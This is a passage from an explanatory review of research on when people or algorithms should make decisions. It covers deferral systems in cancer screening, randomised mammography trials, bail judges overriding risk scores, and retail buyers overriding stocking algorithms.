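Another approach is to change the AI to suit the way people delegate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a theoretical paper, starts from the fact that people can sort cases only by features they can see. Suppose people can tell dark photographs from bright ones, and delegate only the dark ones. An AI that is right on 80% of dark photographs and 60% of bright ones would then help them more than one that is right on 70% of dark ones and 95% of bright ones, even though the second is more accurate overall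 if the two kinds are equally common. The paper proves that there is no limit to how much better the best AI for delegation can be than the AI that performs best alone. The most accurate system a company can buy may therefore not be the one that would help its staff most.

### What changed with newer AI

GoogLeNet is old by 2026 standards, and better models might make fewer errors that people can correct. At least for images, though, combining people and AI still has some potential. Liu et al. (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that models that were more accurate than people overall still made consistently different errors from people. A simple method of combining the two did better than people alone, AI alone or two AIs together.

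Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, added a third option to the choice between person and AI, in which a person classifies the image with the AI's help. In their image data, the best use of limited human time was to leave relatively easy images to the AI, give people the AI's help on images where people and the AI were about equally accurate, and have people work without it on relatively difficult ones. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy also automated the cases in which the AI was confident, but showed people the AI's prediction in all the uncertain ones.

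Results for deferral were much less favourable in a test with a language model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and over 420 people questions that involved specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and spotting deception. The researchers tried several rules for sending questions to people, based on the model's stated confidence and, in some cases, also the people's.

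| | Photographs, 2018 | Mixed questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| AI with deferral to people | 87.0% | 69.3% |
| Perfect chooser | 89.9% | 77.8% (calculated) |

The 2026 figures for people are majority votes of up to three participants, so they overstate how accurate one person would be. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 13% of the photographs, so the questions left somewhat less room for improvement. The bigger difference is that deferral achieved over three quarters of the possible improvement with the photographs but only about a twentieth with the questions. The 0.4-point gain on the questions was far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

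Deferral failed mainly because the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On the questions about deception, it distinguished the two no better than chance. People were also usually no more accurate than the model where its confidence was lowest. On the test questions from that group, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. By contrast, people were more than twice as accurate as GoogLeNet on the images where its scores were low.

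Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly. Where it was wrong, people improved by only about five points, which could be due to chance, so the help mostly led them to answers the model would have given anyway.

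All the participants were laypeople, and experts might correctly answer many more of the questions that the model gets wrong, especially in science. But using experts would not by itself fix the deferral rule, because the model's confidence score is about the same for right and wrong answers, so the rule can't use it to choose which questions to send to them.

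## Scans that an algorithm assigns to doctors or to itself

Doctors who read scans are experts who sometimes know things about a patient that the image doesn't show. Passing difficult cases to them could therefore help more than passing such cases to laypeople, provided the algorithm picks the right ones. In this method, which computer scientists call learning to defer, a program learns from past cases which new ones a model should answer itself and which it should hand to a person.

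Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the rule that produces the fewest errors. The model should defer whenever

chance that the doctor is right on this case > chance that the model is right on this case

The AI in Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment used a cruder rule, because it looked only at its own score.

### The rule on three scans

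Suppose a model estimates the chance of cancer on each of three scans. If the estimate for one is 3%, its answer is "no cancer", which has a 97% chance of being right.

| | Estimated chance of cancer | Chance the model is right | Chance the doctor is right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A, clear and normal | 3% | 97% | 95% | Model |
| Scan B, an unusual shadow | 40% | 60% | 80% | Doctor |
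| Scan C, a blurred image | 35% | 65% | 55% | Model |

The model's prediction for scan C is uncertain, but the doctor would probably do worse, so the model should read it. Over many scans like these, in equal numbers, the rule gives the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the model alone and 77% for the doctor alone. A rule that instead sent the doctor every scan on which the model's chance of being right was below 70% would also score 77%, because scans like C would go to the doctor.

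Like the scoring rule for reliance decisions, this rule weights all errors equally, but missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. The model's "no cancer" result on scan A has a 3% chance of being wrong, so its expected harm is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. If the doctor's 5% error rate consists of 1% missed cancers and 4% false alarms, the doctor's expected harm is 0.01 × 20 + 0.04 = 0.24. The doctor should now read scan A, even though the model is more likely to be right about it.

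### Why the doctor's chance is hard to estimate

The program needs two estimates for every new scan. One is the model's chance of being right, which comes from the model's own score. Anyone with enough past scans and biopsy results can check whether that score is well calibrated.

The doctor's chance of being right is harder to estimate. The program needs past scans with both a doctor's reading and the true outcome. It usually has only the doctor's answer, not how sure the doctor was. Most scans have been read by only one or two doctors, so the program can't calculate how often doctors get a particular scan right. It has to group scans that look alike and use the doctors' average accuracy for each group.

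Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this works perfectly only if no group mixes scans on which the doctor is better with scans on which the model is better. Doctors who can make finer distinctions therefore require finer groups. At the extreme, the program would have to contain so much information about the doctor's judgement that the doctor might become unnecessary.

A program usually cannot defer perfectly when the doctor has information it lacks. Suppose 100 scans look the same to the program, which would get 70 of them right. For half of these patients, the doctor has notes about an earlier operation that explains a scar, and is right 95% of the time. For the other half, the doctor has no notes and is right 55% of the time. The doctor's average is 75%, so the program defers all 100 scans and the doctor gets 75 right. Someone who knew which patients had notes would give the doctor only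 those 50, leave the rest to the program, and get 82 or 83 right. Training the program on more past cases would not close this gap, because it has no access to the notes.

Nalisnick and colleagues find that private information doesn't cause this difficulty if a system combines the doctor's answer with the model's instead of choosing one of them to answer. But then a doctor has to read every scan, and saving doctors' time is one of the main reasons to have an algorithm assign scans.

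### Letting the algorithm settle the clear scans

Breast screening is an obvious place to try deferral, because nearly all the women are healthy and many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A reader's accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared).

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI scores each examination, and the researchers set two thresholds. The AI labels examinations below the lower threshold normal and those above the upper one suspicious. A radiologist decides about the rest without seeing the AI's assessment.

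The researchers tested this on past examinations from the German screening programme. The strictest test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that were not involved in developing the AI. They weighted these to match the true mix of cases in screening, and compared the results with what a single radiologist had originally decided.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
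| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, yet the combination was better than either. This was possible because the AI handled only the examinations where its score was extreme, and it was very accurate on those. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations without a radiologist. At these levels of accuracy, if 60 out of 10,000 women have cancer, a radiologist would find about 52 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 656 healthy women, while decision referral would find about 54 and wrongly flag about 557.

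The thresholds apply only half of the optimal rule, because the system never estimates how well a radiologist would do on a particular scan. However, the researchers used radiologists' past decisions to choose thresholds that worked well for the whole system.

The comparison also favours the system because it is with a single radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two and holds a consensus conference if either finds something suspicious. The data included only cancers that screening had detected, so the test can't show how the AI would handle cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

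Radiologists have since used a version of this system in practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI only advised the radiologists. It tagged some examinations "normal", and if a radiologist saw nothing wrong in one that it rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

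With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the comparison was not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for differences in how radiologists chose.

We can learn more about reliance from the cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. This led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) found cancer. Another 1,905 women were called back after the AI had tagged their examinations "normal", and only 20 of them (1%) had cancer. So when the AI was most confident, following it found far more cancers per recall than going against it. This comparison leaves out the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, some of which may also have been right.

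Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, compared with 2.5% lower when radiologists read everything. Letting the AI decide these clear cases alone would thus have missed a few more cancers but spared many healthy women a recall.

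### Learning from past cases whom to trust

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, comes closer to the full rule because it also learns how well doctors do. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, for each past case it needs the AI's score from 0 to 1, the doctor's opinion, and whether the patient really had the disease, but it never uses the scans themselves.

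CoDoC uses past cases to estimate, at each score, whether the patient would have been better off with the AI's answer or the doctor's. Suppose the AI answers "no cancer" at a score of 0.3, and 1,000 past patients had scores close to this. Twenty had cancer, and doctors caught 14 of them but also raised 60 false alarms. The AI would have missed all 20 and raised no false alarms. Deferring to doctors at this score therefore catches 14 more cancers and adds 60 false alarms, or about four per extra cancer caught, which most hospitals would accept. At a score of 0.02, deferring might add 100 false alarms per extra cancer caught, and CoDoC should use the AI's answer. A setting in CoDoC determines how much a caught cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

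Cancers are rare, so a small hospital may have only a handful at any given score, and raw counts would vary widely by chance. CoDoC smooths the counts by including cases with similar scores in each estimate. With plenty of data, this gave nearly the same results as Leibig's method of searching for the best thresholds. At a US hospital with only 26 cancers to learn from, CoDoC did better.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from Britain and the United States, and on chest X-rays from three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka. In Dhaka, the task was to decide who needed a sputum test, and they tried CoDoC with AI systems from five manufacturers. The table gives sensitivity first, then specificity.

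| | Doctors | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The British test covered 25,856 women and made its comparison with the full procedure of two readers and an arbitrator, a tougher standard than Leibig's single radiologist. False alarms fell from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, a drop of about a fifth (the paper's abstract gives 25%). Readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. British sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that nobody had spotted on the scan. The US sensitivities are based on only about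 30 cancers.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of the five AI systems but not the two best ones. Manufacturer 5's system gained specificity but lost sensitivity, so it was not clearly better overall.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better version of CoDoC could have helped. They let it learn from the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the two best systems. This was because, although radiologists may have been right about some cases that those systems got wrong, the scores didn't show which ones. Xu and colleagues' language model had the same weakness.

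A hospital could run this check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system. It could also use CoDoC to adapt an AI trained elsewhere. The AI's accuracy dropped at a US screening centre that was new to it, but CoDoC, once trained on local cases, still did better than either the AI or the single reader, with less than half the readings. In the British data, CoDoC deferred more scans from women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms, although its inputs didn't include age. That recovered much of the loss in this group, but the radiologists were still better.

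Other researchers have since applied a similar decision model to scarring of the liver, in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at recognising the most advanced stage and the AI was better at early scarring. The system cut the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

All the CoDoC results come from simulations. The researchers combined AI scores with opinions that doctors had given years earlier, before any algorithm was choosing their cases.

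### When radiologists weigh the AI's answer themselves

The more familiar arrangement is to show doctors the AI's prediction and let them decide how far to rely on it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

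Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not, on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the predictions did not help because the radiologists gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

The second error, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to overlook. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease before the scan, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in people with the disease, so the odds become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. The AI then flags the scan, and its flags are also six times as common in people with the disease. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the same shadow triggered the flag, the flag adds no information and the chance is still 40%.

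In this example, the two errors partly cancel. A radiologist who underweights the flag, multiplying the odds by three instead of six, gets 67%, which is closer to the truth. So training radiologists to give more weight to AI could make their estimates worse unless they also learn to notice when its output only reflects what they already know, which is hard to judge when they can't see the system's reasoning.

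Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, the best arrangement gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This supports deferral even where the doctor has private information, because a doctor working alone can still use that information. But the conclusion may not hold outside radiology, since the best policy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky included AI help for people.

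Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the radiology experiment's authors, has taken the idea further. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol want radiologists and AI to do separate tasks, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. Others hope to improve the doctor's own decision instead. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, treats doctors' misuse and disuse of AI second opinions as a barrier to overcome.

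### The Swedish trial and the wider evidence

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening. The trial assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so it avoids the main weakness of the German study. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had screening with AI support and 52,872 had the usual two readers.

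The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The difference could easily be chance, but the result was enough to show that AI support was not appreciably worse. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

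This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but the AI did several things at once. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes them. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images, but showed the marks only for scores of 8 and above. The radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

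The AI chose how many radiologists read each scan and also influenced what they saw. The extra sensitivity may have come from the marks, the scores, or radiologists having more time for difficult scans. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed one group in which the AI only set the number of readers and another in which it only marked findings.

The trial also did not test letting the AI decide when to rely on its own answer, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It came closest with the top 1% of scans, where the AI's answer stood unless a radiologist had a clear reason to reject it.

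Sossavi and colleagues compared three ways of using AI by pooling 13 studies with about a million examinations, including the Swedish trial and Leibig's simulation.

| Role of the AI | Cancers found, compared with usual reading | Women recalled, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the scans (triage) | 2% more | 11% fewer |
| Replaces one of two readers | 2% fewer | 12% more |
| Marks findings for the radiologist | 31% more | No clear increase |

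Only the 11% fall in recalls is large enough, given the uncertainty, to rule out no effect. The 31% figure comes from two studies, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a near doubling. Triage also cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. But the review groups the Swedish trial with systems in which the AI decides cases alone, so its average doesn't show the effect of those systems separately. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before the screening.

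When an AI replaces one of two readers, somebody still has to settle their disagreements. Most of the studies gave that job to another radiologist, which can shift work to arbitration instead of saving it. One German simulation had no arbitration and counted a recall whenever either the AI or the radiologist flagged a scan as suspicious. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that AI is ready to clear normal chest X-rays in clinical practice without a doctor. In the 11 studies they reviewed, the AI sorted between 15% and 99.8% of scans on its own. They report a combined sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%.

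The individual results are less reassuring. The system that sorted 99.8% of its scans missed a third of the abnormal ones. The reviewers rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias. The best result comes from a large study in Russia, also led by Vasilev, in which the AI cleared 315,491 scans and missed an abnormality in 290 of them, or about one in 1,100. The review reports a specificity of 100% for that study, although the AI left 45% of the scans for doctors and the review estimates that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays are usually abnormal. The calculation probably counted all the scans left for doctors as abnormal. The 290 misses are more informative because they show the risk to patients whose scans no doctor reads.

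### How referral may change the doctor

The simulations assume that doctors read a referred scan exactly as well as they would if they were reading all the scans. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues question this assumption in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), because deferral changes the mix of cases that people see.

They first trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all scans to the doctor, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A model trained on few examples of a condition tends to have low confidence in identifying it, so the doctor gets a disproportionate share of these cases.

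The researchers then tested how seeing mostly one kind of image affects people. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 10%. Nobody received feedback.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 78% (calculated) | 75% |
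| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | 65% (calculated) | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind was common and better on the rare kind. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart hardly changed, with the two accuracies averaging 75% in the balanced group and 74% and 72% in the others. They seem to have expected a more even mix and spread their answers to match, as students do when they doubt a run of identical answers in a multiple-choice test. An exploratory analysis fits this explanation, as people in the lopsided groups who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong.

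In a hospital, it matters whether such an error leads to missed cancers or false alarms. Earlier research on visual search found that people tend to miss rare targets, which in screening would be cancers. The galaxy result suggests that they would raise false alarms instead. Radiologists might not make this error, since they know that most women they screen are healthy, whereas the participants had no reason to expect that nine in ten galaxies would be smooth. A system that removes only clearly normal mammograms also raises the share of cancers among the scans that remain. If it clears 600 of 1,000 scans without missing any of the six cancers, the radiologist has six cancers to find among 400 scans instead of 1,000.

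Pesenti and colleagues did not test a remedy. They suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be easy to try, or building systems that predict how the mix of cases will affect the person.

The German screening data show signs of a different effect, in which radiologists look less carefully at a scan once the AI has called it normal. Among examinations that the AI had tagged "normal", radiologists with AI support found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those without it found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Eisemann and colleagues also found that radiologists with AI support typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one with no tag. Normal scans are quicker to read anyway, the numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups of women were not identical, but the effect may well be real. If so, the calculation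 in which nobody reads these scans underestimates how many cancers an attentive radiologist would have found.

For learning to defer, this means that the doctor's chance of being right can change once the system is in use. The program would have to keep estimating that chance from new cases, but doctors would no longer read the scans it keeps for itself, so it would stop learning how well they do on those. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 Australian women about four ways of using AI in screening. The women rejected AI working alone and disagreed about triage, mainly over whether human control requires a person to look at every mammogram. To make triage more acceptable, some proposed that radiologists also read a sample of the scans that the AI had cleared. This would also supply some of the missing data,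 particularly if the radiologists didn't know which scans the AI had already called normal.

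## Judges and shop buyers who may override an algorithm

The strongest argument for leaving the reliance decision to people is that they may have information about the case that the aid lacks, such as notes that explain a scar to a doctor. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician should ignore the formula. But Meehl also argued, according to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, so they can rarely if ever justify setting a valid formula aside. The danger is that they treat much weaker evidence as equally decisive.

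Evidence can be true and relevant but still too weak to justify an override. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 people and gets 80 right. A clinician notices that some of the people seem tired, which is true of 12 of the 20 people the formula gets wrong and 24 of the 80 it gets right. Tiredness is twice as common among the formula's errors, so it is relevant. But a clinician who overrides the formula for all 36 tired people corrects 12 answers and spoils 24, and the score falls from 80 to 68. With this formula, overriding on a clue raises the score only if the clue is more than four times as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. Most clues probably fall short of that ratio, though a broken leg easily exceeds it.

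### Bail judges and a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether overrides by bail judges do more good than harm. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until the case ends. In the mid-Atlantic US city they studied, judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Because the decision has a single lawful aim and researchers can measure the result, bail is a good test.

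The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Judges also receive a written report with information the algorithm lacks, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warning from a court officer that the defendant is a threat to others. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes. They still know much less than a doctor who has examined a patient.

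### What detained defendants would have done

A judge who releases very few defendants will usually have fewer of them commit misconduct, simply by being strict. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

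But the judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date if released.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the court's system for assigning cases. A defendant's judge depends on who is on duty, which is close to random within a given shift and period, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and others release fewer. Suppose that, among defendants below that score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone below the score were released. The algorithm would release this same group if it used that score as its cutoff. The researchers repeated this for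 a range of cutoffs to cover the release rates of all the judges.

The results depend heavily on this step. If the researchers had instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The exact shape of the line seems to matter less. A more cautious version extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst and best cases beyond that, and it still put the share at 87% or more.

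### How the judges' overrides turned out

The main estimate is that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain than the 90%, with a margin of error that runs from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. It also depends on the small difference between the 15.9% misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released and the estimated 14.7% rate if everyone had gone free. Because judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and so that judges were jailing people who were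 safer than those they released. But the 14.7% could easily be off by a point or more, which would remove most of the difference.

The researchers considered whether judges did badly by this measure because they had other priorities. To check whether judges who seemed unskilled were concentrating on serious crimes, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% still did worse. The less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in how often they released people of equal risk, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

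### What the better judges did differently

To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers split all 62 into two groups. The less skilled group contained everyone with at least a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm, and the more skilled group contained the rest. The more skilled group is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, so it probably includes some who don't. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm in the more skilled group, and 3.5 points higher in the less skilled group.

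The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

The two groups of judges also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. For each group, the researchers built a program that predicted the judges' decisions from that information alone, and the two programs would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the program that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. So information the algorithm didn't have seems to have helped the better judges and misled the others.

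In the report, the less skilled judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people whom a court officer had flagged as dangerous, although such a flag does predict misconduct. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

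Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set, as well as from choosing the right people to release. They were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, and supervision and treatment may prevent misconduct. If the conditions helped, that would be a good reason to copy them, but it would weaken the case for letting these judges override the algorithm.

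### Buyers who kept products on the shelves

Businesses can more easily find out what would have happened without an override, because they can try both decisions at once. Kesavan and Kushwaha (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020) ran such a test with a US car parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular shops, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

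For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The experiment covered more than 30,000 products. The same product could stay on the shelf in one shop and disappear from another, so the researchers didn't have to estimate a missing outcome, as the bail study's researchers did.

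Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but the buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

The researchers' explanation is that new products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, while buyers can ask their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its repairs and get parts directly from the manufacturers, so manufacturers know which parts are failing long before the retailer sells any. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often discuss these failures. This gives buyers private information about new parts, but the advantage runs out once a part has been on sale for years, because the algorithm then has sales figures to learn from.

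A separate study of a car-parts retailer found a similar mixture of good and bad overrides. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an article by its researchers in FM Magazine, reports that managers overrode about 48% of the algorithm's stocking recommendations in one product category. Roughly four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Overrides were more useful for new products and for parts with unpredictable demand.

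Some of the bad overrides came from pressure rather than poor judgement. Independent shop owners wanted to hold less stock. When managers overrode the algorithm for those shops, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's own shops. These managers may have known that the part would sell.

### Discretion for some people or some cases

If a few people are good at overriding an algorithm and most are not, a company or court can do better by letting only those few override it. The bail figures give a rough estimate of the gain. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average. They raised it by 3.5 points in the less skilled group and lowered it by 1.5 in the more skilled group, so the more skilled group must have handled about 22% of the cases. If only that group could override, misconduct would be about 0.3 points (0.22 × 1.5) lower than under the algorithm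 alone.

| Who may override | Misconduct per 10,000 released defendants (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Every judge | 1,590 |
| No judge | 1,350 |
| Only the more skilled group | 1,317 |
| No judge, with a more advanced algorithm | 1,310 |

Selective discretion beats both blanket rules, but nearly all of the improvement comes from stopping the less skilled judges from overriding the algorithm. Letting the skilled minority override it prevents only another 33 cases. The last row uses Angelova and colleagues' finding that a more advanced algorithm with the same inputs would reduce misconduct by about 0.4 points. A better algorithm might therefore achieve as much as choosing the right judges, with less dispute. A few judges would probably still beat it, as an estimated 5% did.

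The sum is also valid only if the court knows who the better judges are, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them. An average judge in their data released about 500 defendants in nearly three and a half years. With that many cases, chance alone typically moves a judge's misconduct rate by about 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the better group's advantage. Halving this error would take four times as many cases, or about 14 years on the bench. Judges who are much worse than the algorithm are easier to identify, because their effect is more than twice as large as the better group's.

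Mistakes in choosing which judges may override the algorithm could easily cancel out the gain. Suppose a court tests 100 judges, 20 of them skilled, and the test passes 16 of the skilled judges and 8 of the other 80. Suppose also that, compared with the algorithm alone, each skilled judge lowers misconduct by 1.5 points and each unskilled judge raises it by 3.5. The 16 skilled judges then lower it by a total of 24 points, while the 8 unskilled judges raise it by 28. The court ends up slightly worse off, even though the test classified 88 of the 100 judges correctly. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because unskilled judges who pass by luck are likely to be better than the average unskilled judge.

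Judges' skill seems to last. The correlation between their performance in the first half of their cases and in the second half was 0.64, after allowing for chance. Past records could therefore help a court decide which judges should keep their discretion, particularly if it withdrew discretion from the worst judges first.

The car-parts experiment suggests that it is easier to grant discretion by the kind of case than by the individual buyer. A retailer has thousands of new products and thousands of old ones, so it can soon measure whether overrides help with each kind. Buyers could then decide about new parts and leave the rest to the algorithm.

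More recent field experiments support being selective about which cases people intervene in, though they do not test giving particular people permission to override. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises one by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car parts chain, where people adjusted the forecasts that went into the algorithm instead of overruling its output. This raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gain was largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers, which largely fits the earlier explanation. In another, by Wang and colleagues (2025), people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. People added significantly more value when they overrode the algorithm because of contradictions in its output.

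People with private information also need to know how much weight to give it. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in the same collection, found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and a buyer expects 200. If a supplier has told the buyer about a large order, the true figure may be close to 200. If the buyer only has a hunch, it may be close to 100. Someone who always takes the midpoint would forecast 150, which would be too low in the first case and too high in the second. Telling people which facts the algorithm had already used reduced the problem, because they could see whether their own information was new. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to decide who is skilled.

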